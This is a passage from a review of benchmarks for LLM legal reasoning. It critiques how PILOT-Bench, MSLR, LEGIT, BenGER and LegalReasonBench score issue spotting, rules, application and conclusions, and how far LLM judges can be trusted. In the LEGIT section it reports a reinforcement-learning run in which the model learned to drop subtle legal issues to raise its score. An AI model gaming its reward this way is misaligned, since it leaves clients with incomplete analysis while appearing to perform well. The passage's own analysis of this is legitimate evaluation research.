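A lawyer would also expect the rule task to use Section 103 of the patent statute, which denies patents to obvious inventions, as a major premise, but here it is an issue label. The rule labels are procedural regulations, such as the one for decisions in which the board adds a new ground of rejection, and are closer to a description of the outcome. Scores on this task also depend heavily on the input format. When Jang and colleagues added the text of the patent claims, GPT-4o's exact score fell from 63.1% to 0.4%. When they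 merged the two sides' arguments into one passage, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 49.5% to 77.6%, well above the best score in the table. It is hard to treat either number as a measure of how well a model knows the rules.

PILOT-Bench has no application task. Jang and colleagues explain that connecting rules to facts takes several steps of reasoning, which a classification task cannot capture, and they leave an application task to future work. This is reasonable for a test scored by computer, but the benchmark therefore omits the stage in which a lawyer would argue that an invention is obvious. A model can predict that the board will affirm a rejection without being able to give any reason why the invention fails the legal test.

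### Common sense as a fifth component

MASLegalBench also divides the work by stage, but assigns the stages to different parts of a system. Jing and colleagues took 15 UK data-protection cases and used DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the regulator's findings into 950 questions, 647 yes-or-no and 303 with four options. A coordinating model answers each question with the help of agents for the facts, the legal rules, applying the rules to the facts, and common sense. The agents for facts and rules only pass on passages from the case report. The other two generate new text, and a search program selects which pieces the coordinating model reads.

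Common-sense inferences are often the unstated premises in a syllogism, which is a good theoretical reason to give them a separate component. However, the results provide little evidence that this component helps once the others are present. Jing and colleagues tested five coordinating models with six search settings each, giving 30 comparisons between the system with facts, rules and application and the same system with common sense added. Accuracy rose in 13 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in one. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 82.1% to 81.6% in one setting and rose from 74.1% to 75.2% in another.

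Common sense was more useful as a substitute for the other components. Llama 3.1 8B had its best result, 86.2%, with the common-sense agent alone. MASLegalBench adds common sense as a fifth stage, but Jing and colleagues score only the final answer, so they cannot tell whether the agent's inferences were true or whether the coordinating model relied on them.

### From stage scores to whole answers

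If a model scores 90% on each of the four IRAC stages, but each score comes from a different set of cases, the scores don't determine how often it would get all four stages right on the same case.

Take 100 cases on which it has these same success rates. At each stage the model fails on 10 of them. If it fails on the same 10 cases every time, it gets the other 90 entirely right. If it fails on a different 10 at each stage, 40 cases contain an error and only 60 are entirely right. The stage scores are compatible with both results and with everything in between. In general, if p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>4</sub> are the stage scores and J is the share of cases with all four stages right, then

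max(0, p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>4</sub> − 3) ≤ J ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub>, p<sub>4</sub>).

If errors at each stage are independent, J is the product of the four scores, which here is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. That is much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. Errors might well cluster in practice, since a lawyer who misses the issue will usually choose the wrong rule too, and clustering would push J above 66%.

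The product is also right if each score comes only from cases in which the model got the earlier stages right. LegalBench's conclusion tasks resemble this, because the prompt supplies the correct rule. But the cases in which a model can find the rule itself may be easier than the rest, so its score on those cases may differ from its score when it is given the rule in every case. Even the range from 60% to 90% holds only if the scores would carry over to a common set of cases. That is a substantial assumption, because LegalBench's issue scores come mainly from forum posts and its conclusion scores from subjects such as jurisdiction and trademarks.

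In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) had four models answer 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination and explain their reasoning. Liao measured how often a response both chose the right option and cited the governing provision, though the prompt did not ask for a citation. In criminal law, Qwen3.6 Flash chose the right option in 68.8% of responses and cited the right provision in 65.8%. Given those rates, it could have done both in anywhere from 34.6% to 65.8% of responses. It did both in 44.8%, close to the 45.3% expected if the two were independent.

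For all four models, in both civil and criminal law, the joint rate is within about two points of the product of the separate rates. This is odd, because knowing the governing provision ought to make the right answer more likely. The models may have chosen their answers without using the provisions they cited. Liao also points out that multiple-choice questions can be answered by elimination, and that strict matching can reject a relevant alternative provision. In another test on the civil-law questions, Liao told the models that they could leave out article numbers they were unsure of. Three of them almost stopped citing articles, and their accuracy changed by less than one point.

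These figures show that a model can score high on answers and high on rules but get both right on the same question much less often. They do not establish that IRAC errors are independent, because they cover two parts of a multiple-choice response rather than the four stages of an open analysis.

### Does the design fragment legal reasoning?

The MSLR paper, which introduces a benchmark that compares models' steps with steps written by experts, argues that separate tasks fragment legal reasoning. In practice each stage depends on the last, and lawyers have to notice when the application reveals that they identified the wrong issue. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal software, makes a similar complaint about benchmark scores, noting that a response can identify the right doctrine but apply it wrongly, or reach a defensible conclusion while omitting an important issue. Guha and colleagues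 acknowledge that each LegalBench task measures a single type of reasoning, whereas a law student has to write an answer in which each step builds on the previous one.

Separate tasks isolate skills. When a whole answer is wrong, a grader may be unable to tell whether the model didn't know the rule or couldn't use it. Supplying the rule shows which. Smaller groups of items can locate the problem more precisely. LegalBench's task on hearsay, the rule that limits evidence of statements made outside court, has a group of items in which someone communicates without words, for example by pointing. A model that fails only on those items probably doesn't recognise that a gesture can be a statement.

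Separate tasks are also easy to score. Of LegalBench's 162 tasks, 155 have a fixed set of possible answers, so a computer can mark them. The application stage takes much more work to score because someone has to read the explanations.

This defence supports using the design to find weaknesses, but not to predict whether a model can write a reliable legal analysis. That requires testing whole answers, as LegalReasonBench does with a rubric for each stage. Models can score far lower on whole answers. On a set of professional legal assignments, Artificial Analysis counted a task as passed only if the work met every criterion, and Claude Fable 5 led at launch with 14.2%. Those assignments are also harder than LegalBench's questions in other ways, so the requirement to meet every criterion explains only part of the gap.

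Researchers could easily answer part of the objection with data they already have. Jang and colleagues ran their three tasks on the same appeals but did not report how often a model got all three right. For o3, the separate scores of 59.6%, 53.0% and 58.6% mean that this share could be anywhere from 0% to 53%. It would be about 19% if the results on the three tasks were independent. The researchers could find the actual share by counting the appeals where o3 got all three right.

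## Comparing a model's reasoning with steps written by experts

Researchers can test a whole legal analysis at once by asking lawyers to write out the reasoning for a case and then measuring how much of it appears in a model's answer. A model gets partial credit for the steps it includes, and every stage concerns the same facts, unlike in LegalBench. But the lawyers' reasoning can contain mistakes or omissions, and a good answer can differ from it.

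### From SIRAC to LegalSemi

Kang and colleagues wrote such a key for their 2023 study of ChatGPT. Their dataset, SIRAC, has 30 scenarios about whether a child is a "dependent child" under the Australian statute and 20 about Malaysian contracts. Law students analysed each scenario in wording close to the statute's, put legal concepts in brackets and joined the steps with AND and OR. If a fact was missing, they could assume a default, such as that a twenty-year-old is single, which a later fact could override. Kang and colleagues report an average reasoning path of 7.05 steps, which is the midpoint between the averages for the child scenarios (4.8) and the contract scenarios (9.3). The average over all 50 scenarios is 6.6.

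The students rated 37 of ChatGPT's 40 answers as fluent, though they faulted nearly all of its reasoning. Only one answer cited the right statutes and precedents. In a typical scenario, Anna owes Bob RM10,000, and Bob accepts RM2,500 from her father on the understanding that he will drop the rest, but then changes his mind. ChatGPT wrote that Bob might be able to do so if he had received no consideration (something given in exchange for his promise), but it didn't work out whether he had received any.

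ChatGPT did much better when the researchers supplied the students' reasoning steps. The F1 score for its final answers rose from 0.10 with no steps to 0.89 with every step except the conclusion. The 0.10 is puzzling because it includes a score of zero on the child scenarios, where ChatGPT scored 0.67 in the main test. It is less surprising that ChatGPT scored well when it only had to add the conclusion.

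Kang, Qu and colleagues (2024) followed SIRAC with LegalSemi, a dataset presented in *Bridging Law and Data*. It has 54 scenarios on Malaysian contract law, with an average of 11.25 steps per analysis. Law students and junior lawyers needed about three hours for each scenario. The dataset comes with a knowledge graph that links legal concepts to sections of the Contracts Act, court cases and textbook explanations. A search program's top five results contained 2.9% of the relevant sections when it searched the whole Act, and 32.2% when it searched only the sections linked to the concepts that the annotators had marked.

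For LegalSemi, GPT-3.5 took over comparing answers with the key. To check its marks for the issue stage, people graded answers to ten scenarios from two models, each in three set-ups. Their ranking of the six combinations had a correlation of 0.8 with GPT-3.5's. This suggests that GPT-3.5's marks could distinguish better set-ups from worse ones, but it doesn't show that the marks for individual answers were correct.

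A model can find nearly everything in an answer key by naming far too many items. One LegalSemi result illustrates this problem, which remains even though the models in both studies are now obsolete. Four models had to pick the relevant concepts for each scenario from a long list. Gemini found 93% of the top-level concepts that the annotators had marked, but no model had more than 35% of its picks right.

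### How MSLR built its answer key

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, took their answer key from official decisions instead of writing it from scratch. Their dataset, MSLR, contains 1,389 Chinese documents on insider trading, which means trading shares using important information that is not yet public. China's securities regulator, top court and top prosecution office issued the documents between 2005 and 2024. The dataset has 59,771 step labels, or about 43 per document.

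A law professor and two doctoral students turned the usual reasoning in these cases into a form with more than 40 fields. Master's students trained for two weeks and had to match the professor's labels 95% of the time on 50 trial cases. Two students then independently filled in the form for each case, and a third settled their differences. They completed more than 900 cases. Agreement between annotators was high for legal annotation, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832.

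The researchers next had 19 models fill in the same form, and chose DeepSeek-V3 for its balance of quality and cost. It filled in 70% of the fields the students had completed, and about 77% of those entries were right. The researchers then improved the prompts for the hardest fields and had DeepSeek-V3 draft annotations. A legal expert reviewed the drafts item by item and consulted a second expert about large discrepancies. The alpha of 0.832 comes from the students' independent work, so it doesn't show how many plausible errors the experts missed in DeepSeek-V3's drafts.

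The average of 43 labels is not a count of inferences, because some labels only record basic facts. Each label is an entry in a form that includes the defendant's name, gender and year of birth as well as the legal basis for treating information as inside information.

### IRAC Recall

To score a model's answer, Yu and colleagues count how many of the fields in the reference it matches. If there are N cases, R<sub>i</sub> is the number of reference fields in case i, and O<sub>i</sub> is the number that the model matches, then

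IRAC Recall = (1/N) × Σ (O<sub>i</sub> / R<sub>i</sub>).

Every case counts equally, and so does every field within a case. The paper lists 25 fields for scoring. Fourteen require an exact match, including the dates of the trades, the illegal gain and the size of the fine. The other eleven, such as the content of the inside information and the legal provisions applied, only have to be similar. For these, a program converts the model's text and the reference text into lists of numbers called embeddings, u and v, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

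cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Texts with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, so their cosine is close to 1. Yu and colleagues count two texts as a match if their cosine is 0.6 or above.

In a hypothetical case, a finance director bought shares before a merger, and the reference has ten entries. A model's answer matches eight of them, including the merger, the date she learned of it and the date of her purchase. It misses the legal basis and the fine. It also makes five false statements: that she tipped off her brother, used his account, had a previous conviction and confessed, and that the chairman told her to buy. Its recall is 80%, the same as for an answer with those eight matches and no false statements.

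| | Eight matches, nothing false | Eight matches, five false steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Precision | 8/8 = 100% | 8/13 = 62% |
| F1 | 89% | 70% |

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning steps by recall, precision (the share of the model's own steps that are right) and F1, which combines the two. Kang and colleagues had already used these measures in the SIRAC study, where ChatGPT's assumptions had a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.45.

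Current models can still cite too much. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's reasoning with that of the European Court of Human Rights in recent cases on freedom of expression. GPT-5.4 cited between 81% and 86% of the factual paragraphs that it had received and the Court had cited. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, against the Court's 13. It did not invent any paragraph numbers, so the extra citations were at worst irrelevant.

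That distinction matters when adding precision to IRAC Recall. If a grader counts every step outside the reference as false, a model loses marks for correct points that the expert left out. Someone therefore has to check the extra steps against the law and the facts, which removes much of the convenience of having a reference.

IRAC Recall also ignores the connections between steps. For example, one field records which type of insider the defendant is under the Securities Law. This is the result of a subsumption, but no field records why the defendant fits that type. A model could reach 100% recall with a list of disconnected statements.

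### Scores by model type

Yu and colleagues also had an LLM grade each answer A, B or C (worth 1, 0.5 and 0) for its logic and its coverage of the main legal elements. The table shows their published scores as percentages, averaged for each type of model. The "expert chain" is a prompt that lists the steps to follow.

| Type of model | IRAC Recall: standard prompt | IRAC Recall: expert chain | Judge: standard prompt | Judge: expert chain |
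|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (8 models) | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 70.3 |
| Legal (4) | 41.7 | 44.2 | 28.7 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning (7) | 58.6 | 56.4 | 72.7 | 57.3 |

With the standard prompt, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest recall, at 72.5%. The four legal models did badly, but at least three of them are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are poor evidence that legal training hurts performance. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

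Even an excellent lawyer may be unable to get a perfect score. In a case that Yu and colleagues print, the profit can't be calculated without share prices from the exchange, according to one of DeepSeek-R1's answers. The fine depends on the profit and on a multiplier that the authorities choose, which is between one and five according to DeepSeek-R1. A model without these figures has to guess several of the exact-match fields.

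Yu and colleagues report a significant positive correlation between IRAC Recall and the judge's scores, and treat it as evidence that both measure the quality of reasoning. For the standard prompt, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.85 across the 19 models. Among the eight models with a recall above 60%, however, the correlation is almost zero. For example, the judge gave o1-mini 70% and DeepSeek-R1 95%, although o1-mini's recall was nearly seven points higher. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the overall correlation seems to come mainly from the gap between weak and strong models. The two measures are also not independent, because the judge receives a reference answer taken from the same decision.

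Some direct evidence supports the judge. Legal experts graded 380 of the answers themselves and gave the same letter as the judge 88% of the time, although this figure is not corrected for chance. Raina and colleagues found less support for LLM judges. Three law students scored how fully GPT-5.4 had carried out each step, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the scores of three LLM judges correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges cannot replace people. But Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09 for the students' own scores, because nearly all of them were near the top of the scale. No judge could track such scores closely, so the weak correlations may reflect noise in the students' scores as well as poor judging.

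### Who should design the steps?

MSLR also tests whether a model reasons better when it follows an expert's steps. With the standard prompt, the model receives a description of the case and must write a complete analysis. With the expert-designed prompt, it must also follow a fixed series of steps: how the inside information arose, when the defendant learned of it, the trades, the illegal gains, the law that applies, and the penalty. With a third prompt, the model designs its own steps and follows them.

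The expert chain raised recall for all four legal models and six of the eight general ones. Most of the reasoning models, which already work through a problem at length before answering, did worse with it. QwQ-32B's recall fell from 65.7% to 55.5% and its judge score from 93.7% to 59.9%. The lower judge scores are surprising because the prompt gave the models the same stages that the judge's instructions require for an A.

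DeepSeek-R1 gave a worse answer with the expert chain in a case about an official who bought shares in December 2007. With the standard prompt, it applied the 2005 Securities Law, which was in force at the time. With the expert chain, it cited the 2019 version and was less clear about the legal classification. The judge gave the standard answer an A and the other a C. Legal experts agreed that the standard answer was better, though it did not calculate the illegal gains. Yu and colleagues suggest that the imposed chain disrupts a reasoning model's own approach to the case.

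They found that chains designed by the models worked better than the expert one. The models' chains varied, but together they regularly covered seven core legal elements. The judge's preference for the models' chains is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge read all three answers in one prompt, each labelled with its method. Hiding the labels and shuffling the order would have made the comparison fairer.

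Raina and colleagues got a different result with GPT-5.4, which is also a reasoning model. Their expert prompt described the four questions the Court asks: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The students gave answers from this prompt an average of 4.45 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.22 for answers based on the Court's official guide and 3.95 for answers with no guidance.

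The studies differ in their models, languages, areas of law and graders, so the contrast has several possible explanations. One is that a description of a legal test is more useful to a model than a bare list of headings. Expert guidance does not always harm reasoning models, but it didn't make GPT-5.4's predictions more accurate. With the expert prompt, the model was right in 77% of cases, the same share as a program that always predicts a violation. Without guidance, it got one more case right.

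### Several good answers, one reference

Every score in these studies depends on the reference being a fair standard for other good answers. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a LegalSemi scenario has many plausible analyses, because lawyers can make different assumptions and interpret a rule differently. Each analysis took three hours, so they could not write them all. They asked another annotator whether each analysis was acceptable, and agreement was above 80%. This supports the analyses they chose, but others could also be acceptable.

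If the reference for the bicycle case were Judge A's opinion, Judge B would lose marks for the reading of "vehicle" and for the conclusion, even though both arguments are valid. The same problem can arise in insider trading cases. The law fixes most of the elements, but a date can still be a matter of legal judgement. In the 2007 case, a company reported a plan in March, its parent's leaders met in October, and an official approved a draft in December. A lawyer has to decide when the plan became definite enough to count as inside information. MSLR accepts only one date and requires an exact match.

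### Similar words, different law

Conversely, the similarity threshold of 0.6 may accept answers that a lawyer would reject. "The period ended on Sunday, 15 March" and "the period did not end on Sunday, 15 March" share almost all their words but lead to opposite results in the deadline case. "Article 75 of the 2005 Securities Law" and "Article 80 of the 2019 Securities Law" also have very similar wording. MSLR matches the field for legal provisions by similarity, so DeepSeek-R1 might get credit for citing the wrong version of the law.

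Yu and colleagues could estimate how often this happens by having lawyers read a sample of matched pairs, including some just above and just below 0.6. The experts' check of 380 answers doesn't provide this estimate, because it covered the judge's letter grades and not the matches used to calculate IRAC Recall.

### What an official decision leaves out

A court's written decision is a justification of its ruling, and the people who wrote it knew things that a model may not. *Tergek v Türkiye*, one of the cases in Raina and colleagues' study, concerned limits on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. The Court accepted that the limits had a legal basis because the parties did not dispute it. With the expert prompt, GPT-5.4 suggested that the limits were unlawful. Comparing its answer with the decision counts this against the model, even though it had not seen the parties' submissions.

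Part of GPT-5.4's answer was poor by any standard, because it gave weight to a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned and never committed itself on whether the limits were lawful. It also missed that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, a practical consideration that persuaded the Court. Raina and colleagues describe this as tacit knowledge. In *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, Shen, Xu and colleagues try to make such knowledge explicit by adding "implicit experience" to the facts and evidence in their reference structures. LEGIT's issue trees also come from judgments, so they too can include only what someone wrote down.

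The decisions contain the defendant's objections, and MSLR's form has a field for them, but this field is not among the 25 listed for scoring. Suppose the finance director had argued that she planned her purchase months before she heard of the merger. A model would get no credit under IRAC Recall for examining this defence carefully, but it would gain a point for giving her year of birth.

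## Grading whole answers with rubrics divided by stage

LEGIT, a benchmark of Korean court cases, uses the parties' arguments as its main grading items, unlike IRAC Recall. Graders check whether the model identified each argument and reached the same conclusion on it as the court. A rubric like this lets them grade a whole analysis stage by stage without requiring it to match a reference field by field.

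### Issue trees from Korean judgments

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a dataset built from 24,406 civil and administrative judgments of Korean district courts. The researchers left out types of case in which judges have discretion over the result, such as claims for pain and suffering, so that each case has one correct final order. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned each judgment into a description of the facts and a tree of issues. The researchers corrected 300 test cases by hand and kept the rest for training. In a sample of 50 uncorrected training cases, 46 were fully answerable.

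In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued for payment after a death. The top of the tree contains their claim and the court's order dismissing it. The issue below that is whether the policy covers the death, which it does only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Whether it was external depends on whether the insured person choked or instead collapsed because of an existing medical condition. The branches work like the subsumption steps in Alexy's murder case, because each lower issue helps settle whether the facts satisfy the issue above it.

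The model receives the facts and the claim, and has to predict the order and discuss the issues. If there are N issues below the top of the tree, C is the number that the answer covers, K is the number that it both covers and decides correctly, and F is 1 for the right final order and 0 for a wrong one, then

LEGIT score = 5F + 2C/N + 3K/N.

Suppose a case has four issues, and an answer covers three, decides two of them correctly, and predicts the right order. It scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 8 out of 10. With the wrong order, it would score 3. An answer that gave the right order but discussed no issues would score 5.

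"Correctly" means as the court decided. For an issue about whether an argument succeeds, the only criterion in the grading guide is whether the model's conclusion matches the judge's, so a model can get full marks for a conclusion it reached for a bad reason. LEGIT therefore replaces one final answer with several smaller ones. The median case has seven issues, which makes lucky guessing harder but doesn't test the reasoning within each issue. LEGIT also doesn't score citations. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that stand for the same rule on fraudulent transfers, although a single judgment cites only one or two of them.

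### Missed issues and wrong decisions

GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models that Lee and colleagues tested, with 5.71 out of 10. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier, so the kinds of error they made are now more informative than their scores.

In a decomposition error, the model fails to break an issue into its parts. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small model from LG, never listed the three conditions for an accident in the insurance case. In a deduction error, the model finds the right issue but decides it wrongly. OpenAI's o3 considered the cause of death but relied on a paramedic's report and wrongly concluded that the person had choked.

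Models were more likely to get an issue wrong when they had missed or wrongly decided a sub-issue beneath it, and wrong decisions had a larger effect than missed sub-issues. Lee and colleagues suggest that better reasoning causes better final orders. Another explanation is that difficult cases make models both miss issues and predict the wrong order. Scores fell as the number of issues rose, which fits either explanation.

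Seven licensed Korean lawyers, in two groups that did not communicate, graded answers to 44 of the test cases. Agreement between the two groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87. Agreement with the lawyers on the same measure was 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT and Gemini judges, but only 0.20 for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model.

The lawyers' alpha is far above the 0.09 that Raina and colleagues found among students who rated completeness on a five-point scale. But the lawyers had an easier task, because they compared each answer with a list of issues and decisions rather than rate the quality of its reasoning. Half of the score also depends on the final order, on which two lawyers should rarely disagree.

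Gemini 2.0 Flash, which graded the main results, was usually too generous when it disagreed with the lawyers. It accepted concepts that were similar to the right one but legally different, so the best score of 5.71 is probably somewhat too high. Marking each issue separately still worked better than giving one overall mark. LLM judges agreed with each other less when Lee and colleagues gave them the full judgment and asked for a single score from 0 to 10.

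### Better scores, fewer issues

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of improving Gemma 3 4B. In the first, a search program added ten statutes and precedents to the prompt. This raised the LEGIT score by about 0.4 points, with gains in the final order, coverage and correctness. The gain is puzzling because one of the two search programs tested found only about 4% of the authorities the courts had cited. Lee and colleagues suspect that any legal text in the prompt, relevant or not, leads the model to write more like a lawyer. If so, the higher score doesn't show that the model applied the rules it received. Supplying the authorities the court did cite raised the scores of three models by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

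In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, with its LEGIT score as the reward. The model got more orders and issues right but covered fewer issues. The formula never deducts points for discussing an issue, but they suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues because a wrong decision on one can spoil the issues above it.

The weights make leaving out a doubtful issue a sensible strategy, although a client would usually prefer to hear about it. In a case with seven issues, discussing one and deciding it wrongly earns 2/7 of a point, or about 0.29, while a right final order earns 5 points. The model therefore scores higher on average by leaving the issue out if discussing it would lower the chance of a right order by more than about 6 percentage points.

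### The German four-step scaffold

German law students learn to put their reasoning before their conclusion, in a format similar to IRAC. The format's four steps are Obersatz, Definition, Subsumtion and Ergebnis. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with a 100-point rubric that follows them. The table applies these steps to Judge A's argument about the bicycle in the park.

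| Step | The bicycle case | Grading dimensions and points |
|---|---|---|
| Obersatz (the rule to examine) | Dana might owe a fine for bringing a vehicle into the park. | Issue identification (10), legal grounding (10) |
| Definition (what its terms mean) | A vehicle is anything on wheels that carries a person. | Doctrinal knowledge (15) |
| Subsumtion (whether the facts fit) | Dana's bicycle has two wheels and carried her. | Subsumption quality (15), problem depth (10) |
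| Ergebnis (the result) | Dana brought in a vehicle and owes a fine. | Result correctness (20) |

The last four dimensions are method (10), organisation (5), terminology (3) and formal correctness (2). Method covers all four steps. Unlike IRAC, the German format has a separate step for interpreting the rule. Judge B would write the same Obersatz and report the same facts as Judge A, so a grader could see immediately that the judges disagree about the definition.

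The grading instructions also address two problems with comparing answers to a single reference. An answer that departs from the reference solution can earn comparable points if its position is defensible and well argued, so Judge B need not lose marks for using the narrower definition. Graders also must not penalize the same mistake twice. In the Sunday deadline example, the writer who misdated the order to 3 March would lose marks for the date, but the grader would assess the rest of the analysis as if the date were right. This makes it easier to see which stage contains the error.

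### How models and students scored

Nagl and colleagues collected 581 published exam cases and wrote 15 new ones. They tested 12 models, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. The table shows some of the average scores out of 100 and the share of answers that reached the 50 points needed to pass.

| Author of the answers | New cases: score | New cases: passed | Published cases: score | Published cases: passed |
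|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 93% | 58.7 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 93% | 61.8 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 100% | 60.4 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1 | 67% | 50.1 | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9 | 20% | 35.9 | 6% |
| People without AI | 50.0 | 52% | – | – |
| People with AI | 65.7 | 88% | – | – |

The human participants were 33 volunteers, mainly law students, graduates and trainees, with a few laypeople. They had two hours per case. The leading models did better than the volunteers, but this doesn't show how the models compare with experienced lawyers.

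People who could use any language model they liked scored 15.7 points more than people without one, and the 23 volunteers who worked both with and without one scored an average of 13.1 points more with it. With AI, the volunteers scored about the same as the leading models did alone, so there is no sign that people improved on what a strong model would have written.

Nagl and colleagues do not report average scores for each of the ten dimensions, but they do report scores that exclude the three dimensions of form (organisation, terminology and formal correctness), so the score for form can be calculated from the difference. On the new cases, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 67.6% of the points for reasoning and Qwen3-235B earned 38.2%. For form, they earned about 85% and 75%, and the other ten models scored between them. Weak answers therefore look nearly as professional as strong ones, although the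 judge's marks agree least with human marks on form.

In the published cases, about 20% of the answers from the leading commercial models ran to more than 2,000 words but got at most half marks for subsumption and depth. Open models built a tidy argument on the wrong provisions in 11% of their answers, compared with 3% for the leading commercial models.

Wrong reasoning rarely led to a right result. Among 6,959 answers to the published cases, Nagl and colleagues flagged only 18 with a correct result and weak subsumption, and 16 with a wrong result and strong subsumption. These low counts suggest that the final answer is a good guide to the reasoning, but they may overstate how good. The judge had the reference solution and gave all ten marks in a single response, so a wrong result may have lowered its mark for subsumption. A fairer test would use different graders for the result and the subsumption,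 and hide the result from the one who marks subsumption.

### Can an LLM judge replace a human grader?

Human graders are an unreliable standard in law. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clemens Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average. A gap of that size can separate a bare pass (4 points) from a distinction (10 points).

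For BenGER, three reviewers graded each of 45 answers without knowing who or what had written it. Their highest and lowest marks differed by 5.2 points on average. Nagl and colleagues consider this in line with Hufeld's result, but it suggests more disagreement than among Hufeld's graders, because the gap between the highest and lowest marks grows with the number of graders. If marks are normally distributed, the average gap is about 1.7 standard deviations for three graders and 3.9 for 23. This implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 points among the BenGER reviewers and 1.7 among Hufeld's graders.

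Nagl and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could replace one of their five reviewers, since a judge can be useful without grading perfectly. For every answer a reviewer had graded, they compared how far that reviewer's mark and the judge's mark each were from the other reviewers' marks. The judge passes if it does about as well as at least half of the reviewers, with some allowance for being cheaper.

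| | Answers written by people | Answers written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Cohen's kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reviewers that the judge could replace | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on answers written by people but failed on answers written by models, which are the ones it has to grade for the leaderboard. Five other LLM judges also failed on the model-written answers. The small sample may be part of the reason, since each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of these answers. But the correlation and kappa were also lower, so the result is a reason for caution, though it isn't conclusive.

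The choice of judge affects the scores much more than the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the model-written answers 18 points higher than the reviewers did, while GPT-5.4-mini's marks were within half a point of theirs on average. The pass rate on the new cases ranged from 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge to 88% with Qwen3.5-397B. Yet each alternative judge ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. BenGER is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for judging whether a particular model would pass a German law exam.

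### Exams in Switzerland, practice in China, exercises in the United States

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,537 questions from 340 law exams in English and German. The open questions come with guidance on the expected approach, such as spotting issues, recalling rules or applying them. Models struggled most with open questions that required several steps of reasoning. Nagl and colleagues note that the exams are Swiss and that LEXam's rubric doesn't follow the four German steps.

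*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 850 tasks from legal practice, including consultations, case analysis and drafting. Experts wrote about 12,500 rubric items, roughly 15 per task. None of the ten models tested did well.

Lee Peoples compared five AI tools in April and May 2024, in a study discussed in 2026 by Jotwell, an online journal of reviews. Peoples scored the tools' answers to seven exercises on the four IRAC stages and four other qualities, such as whether the tool invented anything. Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest total, and all the tools did worse as the statutory exercises got harder. The detailed comparisons are not very reliable, because there was only one exercise for each skill and level. For example, Microsoft's Copilot was best at the beginners' exercise on rules and worst at the advanced one. The legal research tool Lexis+ AI had a reported hallucination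 rate of 57%, which would be four exercises out of seven.

### Scores by stage in LegalReasonBench

The most detailed evidence on current models comes from *LegalReasonBench*, a benchmark from the private company micro1. Practising lawyers prepared 50 legal matters with their case files and divided them into 122 successive assignments, mostly legal memoranda. The rubrics contain 2,236 criteria, of which 353 deduct points for errors. A panel classified each criterion by IRAC stage, and three LLM judges vote on whether an answer meets it.

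Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.8% overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.6%, which is too close to rank one above the other. The table gives the scores by stage as percentages. The last two columns show how many points higher the issue score is than the others, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Issue | Rule | Application | Conclusion | Issue minus rule | Issue minus application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
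| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.2 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 17.6 (4 to 33) | 16.3 (3 to 31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 11.7 (−6 to 30) | 12.2 (−4 to 29) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 14.9 (−2 to 33) | 15.6 (1 to 31) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 63.6 | 51.1 | 44.4 | 42.9 | 12.5 (−3 to 29) | 19.2 (5 to 34) |
| Grok 4.7 | 49.7 | 47.2 | 43.0 | 46.4 | 2.4 (−12 to 20) | 6.7 (−7 to 23) |
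| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.2 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 19.3 (1 to 39) | 18.4 (1 to 37) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.9 | 45.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 19.6 (1 to 38) | 24.6 (6 to 43) |
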